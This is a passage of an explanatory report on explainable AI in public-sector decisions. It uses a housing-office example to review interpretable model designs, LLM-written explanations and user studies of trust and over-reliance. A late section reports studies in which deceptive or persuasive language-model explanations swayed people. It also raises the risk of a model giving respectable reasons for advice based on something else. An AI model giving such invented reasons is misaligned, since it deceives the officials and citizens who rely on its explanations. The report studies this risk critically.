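The first stage, φ, is usually a deep network, while the second, ψ, can be as simple as a points table. Developers train the model on examples labelled with both the right concepts and the right outcome, and penalise errors in either. In a housing office, φ might estimate from the tenant's letter whether the tenant has recently lost a job or has offered to repay. An official can follow how these concepts lead to the recommendation, correct any that are wrong and see the new result. The official can't see how φ reached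 its estimates, but can compare them with the letter.

Li and Huai (2026) note in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* that labelling concepts takes extensive expert knowledge and labour, and that labels from language models vary in reliability. According to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a fixed list of concepts reduces accuracy when it omits something relevant. Some designs add an unnamed channel for the missing information, but then part of the recommendation has no named reason.

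*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses captions instead of a fixed list of concepts. A ready-made model writes several captions for an image, and a separate classifier labels the image from those captions alone. A person can compare the captions with the image, but can't see why the captioning model described it that way.

### Concepts that carry hidden information

A concept can also hold more information than its name suggests, a fault called leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a concept named "sports" that also encodes gender. The model's arithmetic would be correct, but a reader who saw only the word "sports" would misunderstand the reason for the recommendation.

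Leakage can occur through small differences in a concept's score. Suppose a housing model has one concept, "stable income", with score c, and recommends approval when 20c − 18.5 is at least zero. Two tenants both have stable incomes, but the first stage has learned to give c = 0.90 to younger tenants and c = 0.95 to older ones. The younger tenant's total is −0.5 and the older tenant's is +0.5, so the model recommends approval only for the older tenant. Both files show "stable income: yes", even though the recommendations differ because of age.

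An office can look for this leakage by rounding every concept to 0 or 1 and checking which recommendations change. Here both tenants would get 1.5 and be approved. Developers can prevent the leakage by training the second stage only on the correct yes-or-no labels, but they may lose accuracy because some of the hidden information may have been useful.

### Matching a case to examples

A prototype network explains its output by pointing to similar examples. Rudin, who helped to develop one, describes how it identifies birds. During training, it selects parts of the training photographs as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then compares parts of each new photograph with the prototypes:

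score for a species = Σ wⱼ × (similarity to prototype j)

The network predicts the species with the highest score. A lay reader can look at the matched pictures and follow the weighted sum. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks the developers built them from.

The similarity calculation stays opaque because it compares activations, and two cases with the same activations can look very different to a person. The tenant who owes 14 months' rent after 12 years at the address has the same h2 as the refused tenant, and would also have the same h1 if their income were €7,500 a month. A prototype layer added to the housing network would then score the two tenants as a perfect match, though a housing officer would not consider them one. The office would also need to invent or anonymise its examples, since it couldn't send one tenant another's file.

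### Different weights for each person

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed self-explaining neural networks in 2018. Unlike a language model giving a self-explanation, these networks don't write about themselves. Their last step is a weighted sum, with weights that the network calculates afresh for each person:

f(x) = θ₁(x)c₁(x) + θ₂(x)c₂(x) + …

The concepts c can be the original features or ones the network learns, and the θ values are their weights. Training penalises weights that don't behave like slopes, so that a small change in a concept changes the output by roughly the amount its weight implies.

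The housing network fits this form if the constant counts as a term. A month of arrears has a weight of −1.5 for the refused tenant and −0.5 for the tenant who has lived at the address for ten years. Each tenant could check their own sum, but neither could see why the weights differ. If the network learns its own concepts, somebody also has to work out what they mean.

### Language models built to be readable

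According to *From Found to Designed* (2026), concept bottlenecks, a type of readable design, came from work on images and tables, and language model researchers have only recently begun to treat concepts as part of a model's core structure.

The company Guide Labs built a concept bottleneck into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, which Madsen and colleagues describe. A transformer turns the text into a vector of activations at each position, and a concept module rewrites that vector as

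h = k + u + ε

Here, for each token, k is a weighted sum of directions for at most 32 named concepts, chosen from a library of 33,732. The vector u is a similar sum for at most 128 concepts that the model found itself and nobody has named, and ε is the remainder. The model's last step is linear, so the score of every possible token splits exactly into contributions from k, u and ε. If the model advised a housing office to refuse an application, an official could see how much a named concept such as rent arrears contributed to the word "refuse".

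Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks, while six older open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. After training to follow instructions, it solved 49% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 78% for Meta's Llama 3 8B. The other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so these gaps don't measure the effect of readability alone. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept module, and report that the module reduced performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale.

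In the exact split of the output, named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 89% of the contributions, but that figure doesn't show how much came from the named ones. The names also vary in quality. Nine people looked at lists of words typical of 100 named concepts. They recognised a clear concept in 55% of their responses and found the list incoherent in 17%. The transformer that decides which concepts are present is still as hard to read as any other.

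OpenAI tried to make a model's internal calculation readable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They then removed every part that a model didn't need for a given task. Choosing the right closing quotation mark took 12 units and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and a later component copies that information to the end of the text. Across 20 simple tasks, the necessary parts were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

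Reading one of these mechanisms let the team predict a mistake. The model determined how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal over the whole text, so the team expected a very long list to weaken the signal and cause errors. Long lists did cause errors, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues struggled to exceed tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models readable, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Interpreting each of the three mechanisms they studied closely took a researcher about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since reported that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a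 time, which is not true of an ordinary model. But matching quotation marks, which one of these models can do, is a much simpler task than advising on a tenant's letter.

### Letting a language model read and a simpler model decide

Leonelli replies to Rudin that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree, and proposes dividing the work. A language model extracts facts from the documents. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables linked by explicit probabilities, does the reasoning, and a language model puts the result into words. Experts and legal authorities specify the diagram in advance, so a citizen can challenge a particular link in it.

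For benefit claims, the diagram would always include employment status, income, residency and contribution record. If the extracted facts conflicted, the system would have the language model reread the documents. This is a proposal, and Leonelli considers translating ordinary language into fixed variables its most uncertain part.

The housing office could try a simpler version with its points table. A language model would read the ledger and the tenant's letter and fill in income, arrears and years at the address. The tenant would check the three figures to catch any misreading, and the office would then use the table to add up the points.

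The table would leave out everything else in the letter, such as a job starting next month, so an official would still have to read the letter and decide how much those other details should count.

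## Writing the explanation for a citizen or an official

A points table is almost a letter already, but most methods leave an engineer with numbers that few other people could use. For the refused tenant, measured against the typical applicant, the result might be this chart:

| | Effect on z |
|---|---|
| Typical applicant | +4 |
| Income | −1 |
| Arrears | −2.5 |
| Years at the address | −1 |
| This tenant | −0.5 |

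The chart is correct but nearly useless to the tenant. It doesn't show that the office has three months of arrears on record, what total the tenant needed, or what to do next. To turn it into a usable explanation, a writer has to find out what the reader needs to know, select the facts, put them into words, state the uncertainty, check the text against its source and offer a next step. The law sets minimum contents for some of these explanations, but readers often want to know more.

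### What people ask

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people with little knowledge of AI, including job-seekers, job counsellors, retired people and care workers, and let them ask their own questions about a system. Half considered a program for predicting job-seekers' chances of employment, which a company had built for the Austrian employment service but which never went into use. The other half considered a wristband that detects falls. Each person had to vote on adopting the system and could first question the researcher for 15 minutes. They then had another 15 minutes with a list of typical questions that earlier research had collected from AI practitioners.

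The team sorted the questions into a "question bank" with four categories. The last column below applies each category to the housing office.

| Category | Questions asked | What the refused tenant might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 69 | Why does the office use a program for this, and who is responsible for it? |
| Usage | 89 | Did a person look at my request, and can somebody correct a mistake? |
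| Data | 43 | Which past tenants did the program learn from? |
| Specifications | 187 | Which facts about me counted, and how often is the program wrong? |

The last total overstates people's interest in technical detail, because participants asked many of those questions only after seeing the list. The questions also differed by system. Of the 31 questions about features, 28 concerned the employment program, and most came before anyone had seen the list. Of the 31 about everyday operation, 30 concerned the wristband. People who considered the employment program also asked why the agency wanted it and whether counsellors would still get to know their clients through conversation.

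These people were voting on a system, and only six questions asked how it would handle a particular case. A tenant reading a refusal probably wants to know that first. The housing office could answer the general questions once, on a public web page, and use the letter only for the tenant's own case.

A second study, *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), gave 43 people 36 cards about the same employment program. Each card had a question and a short answer, and the cards came in three levels of detail. Twelve people worked alone and the rest in eight groups. They had to solve four tasks about a fictional job-seeker, such as working out whether he could appeal, and then decide whether the agency should use the program.

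People working alone got about three of the four tasks right on average, and people in groups about two. Education may explain part of the difference, because eleven of the twelve who worked alone had been to university, compared with about half of those in groups. Groups were better at finding arguments. In one group, a member noticed that the program gave a 30% chance of employment to a woman with a degree who would be working in IT, and a 52% chance to a man with compulsory schooling who worked in cleaning. The group then discussed whether that made sense. Several people who worked alone said they missed this kind of exchange.

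The two groups of job-seekers had the most trouble. One member compared the cards to letters from a court: "I understand every single word, but I don't understand the context." Another gave up on a task, saying they were too stupid for it. Such a program would score job-seekers, so an office should test a draft letter on some of them before sending it out. The letter can also name an advice service, since many readers will want to go through it with someone they trust.

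### What officials prefer

Staff at the car manufacturer BMW assess requests for goodwill contributions towards repairs, and a model suggests how much the company should pay. In *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024) showed four ways of presenting an explanation to 23 people who use, build or check this system. About half preferred a text based on feature importance, and the preference was strongest among the assessors who use the system. The team had expected staff to favour explanations in the form of rules, because the company already used a rule-based system. However, the text only ranks the features and can't show how much each one mattered.

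The typical respondent agreed that the explanation increased their trust and would lead them to follow the suggestion. The survey didn't test whether the suggestions were right, so this willingness to follow them could be a sign of over-reliance, which Haas and colleagues warn about.

Officials may also want help deciding what to do for the person in front of them. *Explaining It Your Way* (Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a design workshop with five Estonian unemployment consultants, whose software predicts whether a client will find work within 180 days. The consultants designed screens with detailed feedback and suggestions to help them support their clients.

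All four studies are evidence of what people ask for and like. None of them shows that people decide better with it.

### Selecting the facts and finding the words

The housing network has three inputs, so the letter can include them all. The Estonian tool uses about 60, and a letter that listed them all would make the ones that mattered hard to find. A writer can start with the facts that separated the applicant from people who were only just approved, then add any that the applicant could easily check or change. The letter can leave out the hidden units and the total z, which can stay in the file.

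It is hard to put an attribution into words without misleading the reader. An engineer may say that arrears "contributed −2.5", and a tenant is likely to read "contributed" as "caused". The tenant might then expect that clearing the arrears would raise the total by 2.5. It would raise it by 3.5, from −0.5 to 3, because the Shapley value splits the joint effect of arrears and years between the two features. A reader may also take the number as proof that people with arrears fail to keep to payment plans, but an attribution describes only the network, not tenants.

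Giving one number per feature also leaves out how features work together, such as the extra weight the network gives to arrears when the tenancy is short. "Arrears counted more heavily because you have been here for only one year" is more informative than "Arrears lowered your score", and it gives the reader something to object to.

Printing the score as 37.75% would be false precision, because nobody has established that it is that accurate. Vague words can also confuse readers. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, found that language models sometimes disagreed about how a text ranked its features when it used words like "slightly" and "minor". A sentence about months and euros avoids both problems, because the reader can compare the figures with a bank statement.

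Technical labels also need care. One counsellor in the first study by Schmude and colleagues asked what the feature "regional labor market" meant. When told that it also stood in for where a person lives, the counsellor called it discriminatory. A job-seeker didn't understand what it meant for a system to be "trained". Wording such as "the program learned from the records of earlier tenants" would be clearer.

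### A letter and a note

The letter to the tenant could read:

> We have refused your request for a payment plan. A computer program recommended refusal, and an official then read your request and made the decision. The program used three facts from our records: your income is €2,000 a month, you owe three months' rent, and you have lived at your address for one year. It would have recommended approval if just one of these facts had been different: if you had owed two months' rent, had an income of €2,500 a month, or lived at your address for a year and a half. We ask you to check the three facts. If one is wrong, you can call us or send us a payslip, a bank statement or your rental contract, and we will correct the record and look at your request again. If the facts are right but you disagree with the decision, you can ask for a review. The tenants' advice service can help you free of charge.

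The official needs a different text, and needs it before deciding:

> The program recommends refusal because the score is 0.38, below the approval threshold of 0.5. It used an income of €2,000, three months of arrears and one year at the address. With two months of arrears the score would be 0.73, so check the rent ledger for payments recorded late before you decide. The error rates are invented for this example. Of every 100 tenants who scored between 0.30 and 0.49 and got a plan anyway, 41 kept to it. Of every 100 who scored 0.5 or more and got a plan, 24 did not keep to it. The program was not given the tenant's letter, the reason for the arrears, or information about any new job, illness or other debt. It counts arrears more heavily against people who are new to their address. Consider whether that is fair here, and record your reasons whether or not you follow the recommendation.

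Neither text contains an attribution, because the chart compares this tenant with a typical applicant and neither reader asked for that comparison. An official who wants it can have it, provided the note describes the typical applicant.

The error rates are more useful to the official than the score alone. An official who sees only 0.38 may regard the matter as settled. One who also reads that "41 of every 100 kept to it" can see that refusing everyone with such a score would turn away many people who would have paid. A real office would have to word this figure carefully, because it would know the outcome only for tenants whom officials approved against the recommendation. Officials may have approved them because something in the file looked promising, so the rate among the others could well be lower.

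The letter's first paragraph is acceptable only if it is true. An office whose officials sign refusals unread can't send it.

### When a language model writes the text

A program can produce these two texts by filling in the figures in a template. Templates become clumsy with dozens of features, so many developers now have a language model write the explanation instead. They compute attributions, usually SHAP values, and put the largest ones into a prompt with the person's data and an instruction to explain the decision in plain language. The language model is describing a different model, so this is not a self-explanation, and developers can check the text against the table of attributions.

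*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) is the largest of the recent tests. It used datasets on credit, employment, school performance and law school admission, and took from each 100 people who had received an unfavourable prediction. Five language models each explained every case, using the three largest SHAP values for that case. The table gives the share of statements that matched the source.

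| Language model | Feature's value | Direction of its effect | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

A wrong direction is the most harmful of these errors because it presents a point in someone's favour as a reason for refusing them. Each letter describes three features, so if the errors were independent, about 4% of letters from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 64% of those from GPT-4o mini would get at least one direction wrong. Stronger models released since then probably make fewer such errors.

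In 86% of the wrong directions, the text presented a favourable feature as a reason for the bad outcome. In the old German credit data, for example, a credit history labelled "critical" surprisingly counted in applicants' favour, and GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. A language model could make the same error with the refused tenant. Measured against the narrowly approved tenant, the refused tenant's income has an attribution of +0.5, but a model asked to explain the refusal might easily write that "your limited income also counted against you".

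Some models generated false reasons when the table contained none. For a third of the students, all three of the largest attributions pointed towards passing. Two of the models then described strengths as risks, writing to students who had never failed a class that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini also sometimes changed the facts. It wrote to employees who had received outside job offers that they "have had limited external offers", and suggested that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role.

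These errors affected some groups more than others. In the employment data, one to five years of experience was always favourable, but GPT-4o mini described it as unfavourable in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had experience in that range, so it got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Hiding gender and age from the language model did not remove such gaps, because the experience figure triggered the errors.

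Giving the model personal characteristics caused other problems. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could see law school applicants' race, it told 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones that race and gender had played no part. These disclaimers used up space in a text limited to 250 words. The explanations for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the less important features, compared with 28% when the model could not see race. Van den Bulck and colleagues found no significant differences between groups when they used the two most accurate models and withheld these characteristics. However, an office that runs a small model on its own computers to keep tenants' files private may get less accurate letters.

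Strict instructions don't guarantee an accurate explanation. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) gave a small language model the four strongest factors in a credit decision, with their signs, and told it to leave out numbers. In the case they examined, the text described three factors as raising the risk when the attributions showed that they lowered it. One case can't establish how often this happens.

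Language models explain predictions less reliably when the prompt leaves out the feature attributions. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial language models to list the most important features behind loan predictions. The language models almost always kept the right features when the prompt included the credit model's ranking, but their lists generally matched that ranking poorly when they had to work it out themselves.

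### Checking the text against its source

A system by He and Martens checks explanations as part of writing them. A language model extracts each feature's value, direction and rank from the finished text. An ordinary program compares these with the SHAP table and reports any mismatch, and the writing model then revises the text. The test used 100 texts by a DeepSeek model, chosen as the worst of four batches, and 31 of them contained at least one wrong value, direction or rank. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing the extraction and revision, only three faulty texts remained after two revisions.

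After another step edited the texts to read more smoothly, 25 to 28 faulty texts remained, depending on the version. The editing model moved similar features next to each other, so they were no longer in order of importance, and sometimes suggested reversing an effect to fit common sense. Human editors can make the same mistakes, so an office should run its check after the last edit, including any by its communications staff.

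The check establishes that the text matches the table, but not that the table is faithful to the model. It also does not cover the reasons that a language model adds around the facts. One text about a football match passed even though it said that the team's 22 fouls "likely" reflected poor discipline, when the SHAP table held only the number of fouls and its effect. A letter to the tenant could similarly say "three months of arrears, which suggests that you have difficulty managing money". The figure would be right, but the insulting inference would have no source. A person has to look for such additions and delete them.

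For the housing letter, the full check takes a few minutes. Someone compares the three figures with the ledger and the tenancy file, runs the network with each of the three changes, and removes any statement that neither the records nor the network supports. If the office then uses a language model to translate the letter, someone who reads the tenant's language has to check it again.

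## Testing whether people understand and decide better

A letter whose figures all match the ledger and the network can still give the tenant a false idea of why the office refused, and an equally accurate note to the official can lead to worse decisions than the score alone would have. Detecting these problems requires testing the explanations with readers, which researchers seldom do. According to the title of a paper cited in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), under 1% of explainable AI papers validate explainability with humans.

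### What to measure

| Measure | How to get it for the housing office's note | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Describe a new case and ask what the network will recommend | Whether the reader can tell good advice from bad |
| Felt understanding | Ask how well the reader understands the recommendation | Whether that understanding is correct |
| Trust | Ask whether the reader believes the program used the right information | Whether the program deserves the trust |
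| Agreement | Count how often officials follow the recommendation | Whether they follow it when it is right |
| Correct decisions | Compare the decisions with known outcomes | Why the decisions got better or worse |

The comprehension test is the one researchers run on self-explanations, except that a person, instead of a model, guesses what the network will decide in a new case. The case has to be one that the note doesn't already answer. The office could describe a tenant with the same income and arrears as the refused one but ten years at the address. The network approves this tenant, with z at 1.5, so an official who has concluded that three months of arrears always means refusal will guess wrong. Asking about two months of arrears would only test memory, because the note gives the answer.

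Trust is harder to compare between studies. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 texts, reports that researchers often measure reliance by observing what people do, but usually measure trust by asking questions that vary a lot and seldom come from a standard scale.

### Why agreement misleads

Suppose officials decide 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and the model's recommendation is right in 80 of them. The office first gives officials the recommendations without explanations, then with explanations.

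| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a right recommendation | 70 | 76 |
| Rejected a right recommendation | 10 | 4 |
| Followed a wrong recommendation | 10 | 16 |
| Rejected a wrong recommendation | 10 | 4 |
| **Agreement with the model** | **80** | **92** |
| **Correct decisions** | **80** | **80** |

A decision is correct if the official follows a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one. Officials made 70 + 10 = 80 correct decisions without explanations and 76 + 4 = 80 with them. With explanations, they accepted six more right recommendations but also six more wrong ones. A supplier could still truthfully advertise that explanations raised acceptance from 80% to 92%.

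The officials have also become worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Without explanations, they followed 88% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they followed 95% and 80%. Over-reliance, which means following a recommendation when it is wrong, has therefore risen by 30 percentage points. Approving every recommendation unread would also get 80 cases right, so human review with explanations adds nothing to accuracy.

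Even these counts don't show whether the model influenced anyone. An official who refuses a tenant after the network recommends refusal may have intended to refuse anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore compares each person's judgment before seeing the advice with their judgment afterwards, and looks only at cases where the first judgment and the advice differ:

| | Person keeps the first judgment | Person switches to the advice |
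|---|---|---|
| Person right at first, advice wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Person wrong at first, advice right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

This definition of over-reliance is narrower because it excludes people who were already wrong before the model agreed with them. Those errors still harm the tenant, so an office should count them too, but it can't attribute them to the explanation.

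### Citizens trust a decision more when it comes with an explanation

*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports two experiments with representative samples of citizens. Both used a mock version of a recommender system that the Dutch police use. In the first, with 717 people, explaining the procedure, the rationale for the recommendation, or both raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second, with 1,005 people, tested specific instructions for getting the service a person wanted. The researchers conclude that explanations in any form strengthen trust, and suggest that citizens may be responding to the visible effort to explain, regardless of what the explanation contains.

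Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin found something similar for bad news. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine an unfavourable court decision made with the help of AI. One group got no explanation, another learned how the AI worked, and a third learned how it had reached its recommendation. All the ratings were on a seven-point scale, and ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives the averages:

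| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

The 1.4-point rise in the first row is large, but it only takes people from distrust to slightly above the middle of the scale. Explanations raised trust mostly by making people feel fairly treated. Respect was the strongest part of that feeling and accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

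A court or housing office may like these results for a bad reason. If any explanation raises trust, even a vague or unfaithful one will, so a rise in trust doesn't show that the explanation is good. Fewer appeals save money and spare people a hopeless fight only if the people who give up had no case. Studies that ask participants to imagine a ruling can't test this, because the participants have no real file in which they could find a wrong figure.

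An office can test this by sending two versions of its letter to volunteers who play the tenant and know the tenant's true circumstances. In one version the recorded figures are correct, and in the other the arrears are a month too high. Suppose half of the volunteers would appeal against a refusal without reasons, whichever version they got, and compare two possible explanations:

| Share who would appeal | Correct records | Wrong records |
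|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 50% |
| Explanation A | 30% | 70% |
| Explanation B | 30% | 30% |

If one refusal in five is based on a wrong record, explanation A reduces appeals from 50 per 100 refusals to 38, and explanation B reduces them to 30. B discourages some wrongly refused tenants from appealing, even though it would look better in a report on trust or workload. A lowers tenants' trust when they have reason to distrust the decision, as a good explanation should.

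### Police officers and their own judgment

Unlike these citizens, officials usually have an opinion of their own. *‘Just like I thought’*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, tested whether an explanation can change it. 124 Dutch police officers read up to three written scenarios each (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and gave 294 responses in all. In each scenario, the officer had to help fence off the area, and a mock AI system recommended one of two locations based on the predicted escape route. Earlier interviews with officers had established which location fitted professional experience. After a cash machine robbery, for example, officers expect the robbers to escape in a fast car by motorway.

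The system recommended either the expected location or the other one at random, with or without giving a reason. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

| Average trust | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation went against the officers' experience | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Recommendation fitted the officers' experience | 5.26 | 5.25 |

When a recommendation fit the officers' experience, their trust in it rose by an estimated 0.38 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Adding an explanation raised trust by an estimated 0.13 points (−0.13 to 0.40), so an explanation could have no effect or about as much as a recommendation's fit with experience. The odds that an officer followed a recommendation rose by about 28% with each additional point of trust.

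Selten and colleagues take this as evidence of confirmation bias, the habit of accepting information that supports what one already thinks. This is partly reassuring, because officers who weigh advice against their experience will catch some of the system's mistakes. But the same habit would stop a good system from correcting an officer's prejudice. The scenarios had no right answer, so the experiment can't show which happens more often. The explanations were also thin. One was that robbery suspects often flee via the motorway, which an officer already knows and can't check for the case at hand.

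### Feeling informed and being informed

In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) measured both how well people thought they understood a system and how well they actually did. They showed 410 HR managers in Germany a dashboard that ranks job applicants, modelled on a real product. Each manager saw the dashboard first without an explanation and then with one of three explanations, which showed the important features, a counterfactual ("What if?"), or the criteria behind the ranking. Managers rated each version for qualities such as transparency and usefulness. They also answered "yes", "no" or "you can't tell" to five factual statements about what it showed.

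All three explanations improved the ratings by an average of 0.2 to 0.3 points. The scores for the factual statements did not follow this pattern. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of five before and after the explanation, with managers grouped by how they rated their own knowledge of AI.

| Explanation | Low AI knowledge | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
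| Counterfactual | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. Guessing at random among three answers would give 1.67, so the managers who saw the ranking criteria did only a little better than chance. They still rated this dashboard higher than the plain one.

The one clear success calls for some caution. The high-knowledge managers who got the important features had started at 1.98, well below the high-knowledge managers in the other two groups. Kalff and Simbeck suspect this difference was due to chance, so part of the rise to 3.35 may be a return to a more typical score. Because the plain version always came first, tiredness could also have lowered the later scores, though that alone would not explain why scores differed so much between the three explanations.

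The result for counterfactuals matters for the housing letter because the letter relies on a counterfactual. The letter might do better, because a tenant reads about familiar facts, while the managers were reading about other people. But a ranking is a harder case than a refusal, because an applicant's place also depends on everyone else's. The office should test the letter before assuming that it does better.

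*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of where hospital staff look when they get an explanation. The 16 participants, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants, wore eye-tracking glasses while accepting or declining suggested changes to a shift plan. Each person handled six suggestions with short reasons, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without.

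| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, out of six | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 5.69 | 5.75 |
| Share of viewing time on the suggestions (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time on the shift plan (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |

Giving reasons hardly changed what people did or how sure they felt, but it shifted their attention from the plan to the advice. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons reduced the need to check the plan by eye. A more worrying possibility is that people checked less because a reason was there, whether or not it was good. The study can't show which explanation is right because it didn't score the suggestions as right or wrong. With 16 participants, it could also have missed a moderate effect on acceptance.

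The same participants also saw forecasts of staffing needs with a shaded band for uncertainty and a button that opened an explanation of the band. They were nearly perfect at naming the days that needed action, with average F1 scores of 0.94 and above, but scored between 0.28 and 0.50 at naming the days with the highest or lowest uncertainty. The band also lowered their confidence from 5.00 to 3.94. Some loss of confidence is reasonable when a forecast is uncertain, but people who misread the band couldn't tell which days warranted it.

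### What explanations add to the accuracy of decisions

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles in a meta-analysis, a joint statistical analysis of separate experiments. All of them measured how often people made the right choice in tasks with two options. Haag reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly

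g = (average accuracy in one group − average accuracy in the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much accuracy varies from person to person. If it were 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 would mean that one group got 5 more cases right in every 100 than the other.

| Comparison | Participants | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
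| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

People do better with explained advice than without help, but comparison with advice alone shows that most of the improvement comes from the advice. With the standard deviation assumed above, explanations would add about one correct decision in 100. Even this may be an overestimate, because the benefit in studies with a low risk of bias was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It was 0.11 where Haag had some concerns about a study's methods and 0.28 where the risk of bias was high. Explanations that listed features, gave a counterfactual or showed similar examples did not differ significantly in their effect.

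An average near zero can hide some explanations that help and others that harm, but in this case a few studies accounted for most of the variation. After Haag removed five unusual results, the benefit was still about 0.10 and the remaining results mostly agreed. The typical explanation in these experiments therefore seems to improve accuracy very little. The experiments are weaker evidence on whether an explanation written for a particular task would help more.

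### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

Most of that research concerns charts and lists. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fluent paragraphs written by a language model do better. Each of 320 people made 20 predictions, either about whether a student would pass a course or about whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. Some saw only the prediction, and others also got an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

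The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but people who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction. Marusich and colleagues found that much of this increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, as in the invented table of 100 cases. People with no explanation were fairly good at sensing when to disagree, and the explanations weakened this ability.

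Making the explanations more persuasive didn't lead people to agree with the AI more. With the extreme style, they relied on the AI less, perhaps because they found the explanations overdone, and took longer to decide. About 30% of participants who saw a bare prediction or a neutral explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who read persuasive ones, though this difference could be due to chance. Judging by these results, an office has little to gain from asking a language model for a "convincing" explanation.

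The model's explanations in this experiment always supported its own prediction, and it was not instructed to deceive. The explanations could still mislead, because they were as fluent for wrong answers as for right ones. Marusich and colleagues cite Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who found that people tend to overestimate a language model's accuracy when it explains its answers.

In an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2025), also cited there, deceptive explanations by language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. A deceiver can choose whatever reasons sound best, without being limited to the real ones. For the housing office, the closest risk to this is that a model gives respectable reasons for advice that depended on something else. Such an explanation would do well on a test that measures only whether officials find the text convincing.

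### Making a wrong answer cheap to detect

People check a recommendation when checking seems worth the trouble. If p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong and L is the cost of acting on a wrong one, a check that always finds the error is worth making when its own cost c satisfies

c < p × L

Suppose one recommendation in five is wrong, and each wrong refusal later takes the office an hour to put right. A check is then worth up to 12 minutes of an official's time. If finding the relevant entry in the rent ledger takes 20 minutes, a busy official will sensibly skip it. A note that says "three months of arrears, last payment recorded on 2 May" and links to the entry might cut this to two minutes. The phrase "high-risk payment profile" is also an explanation, but it doesn't shorten the check. This calculation counts only the office's time, and including the harm to the tenant would justify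 a longer check.

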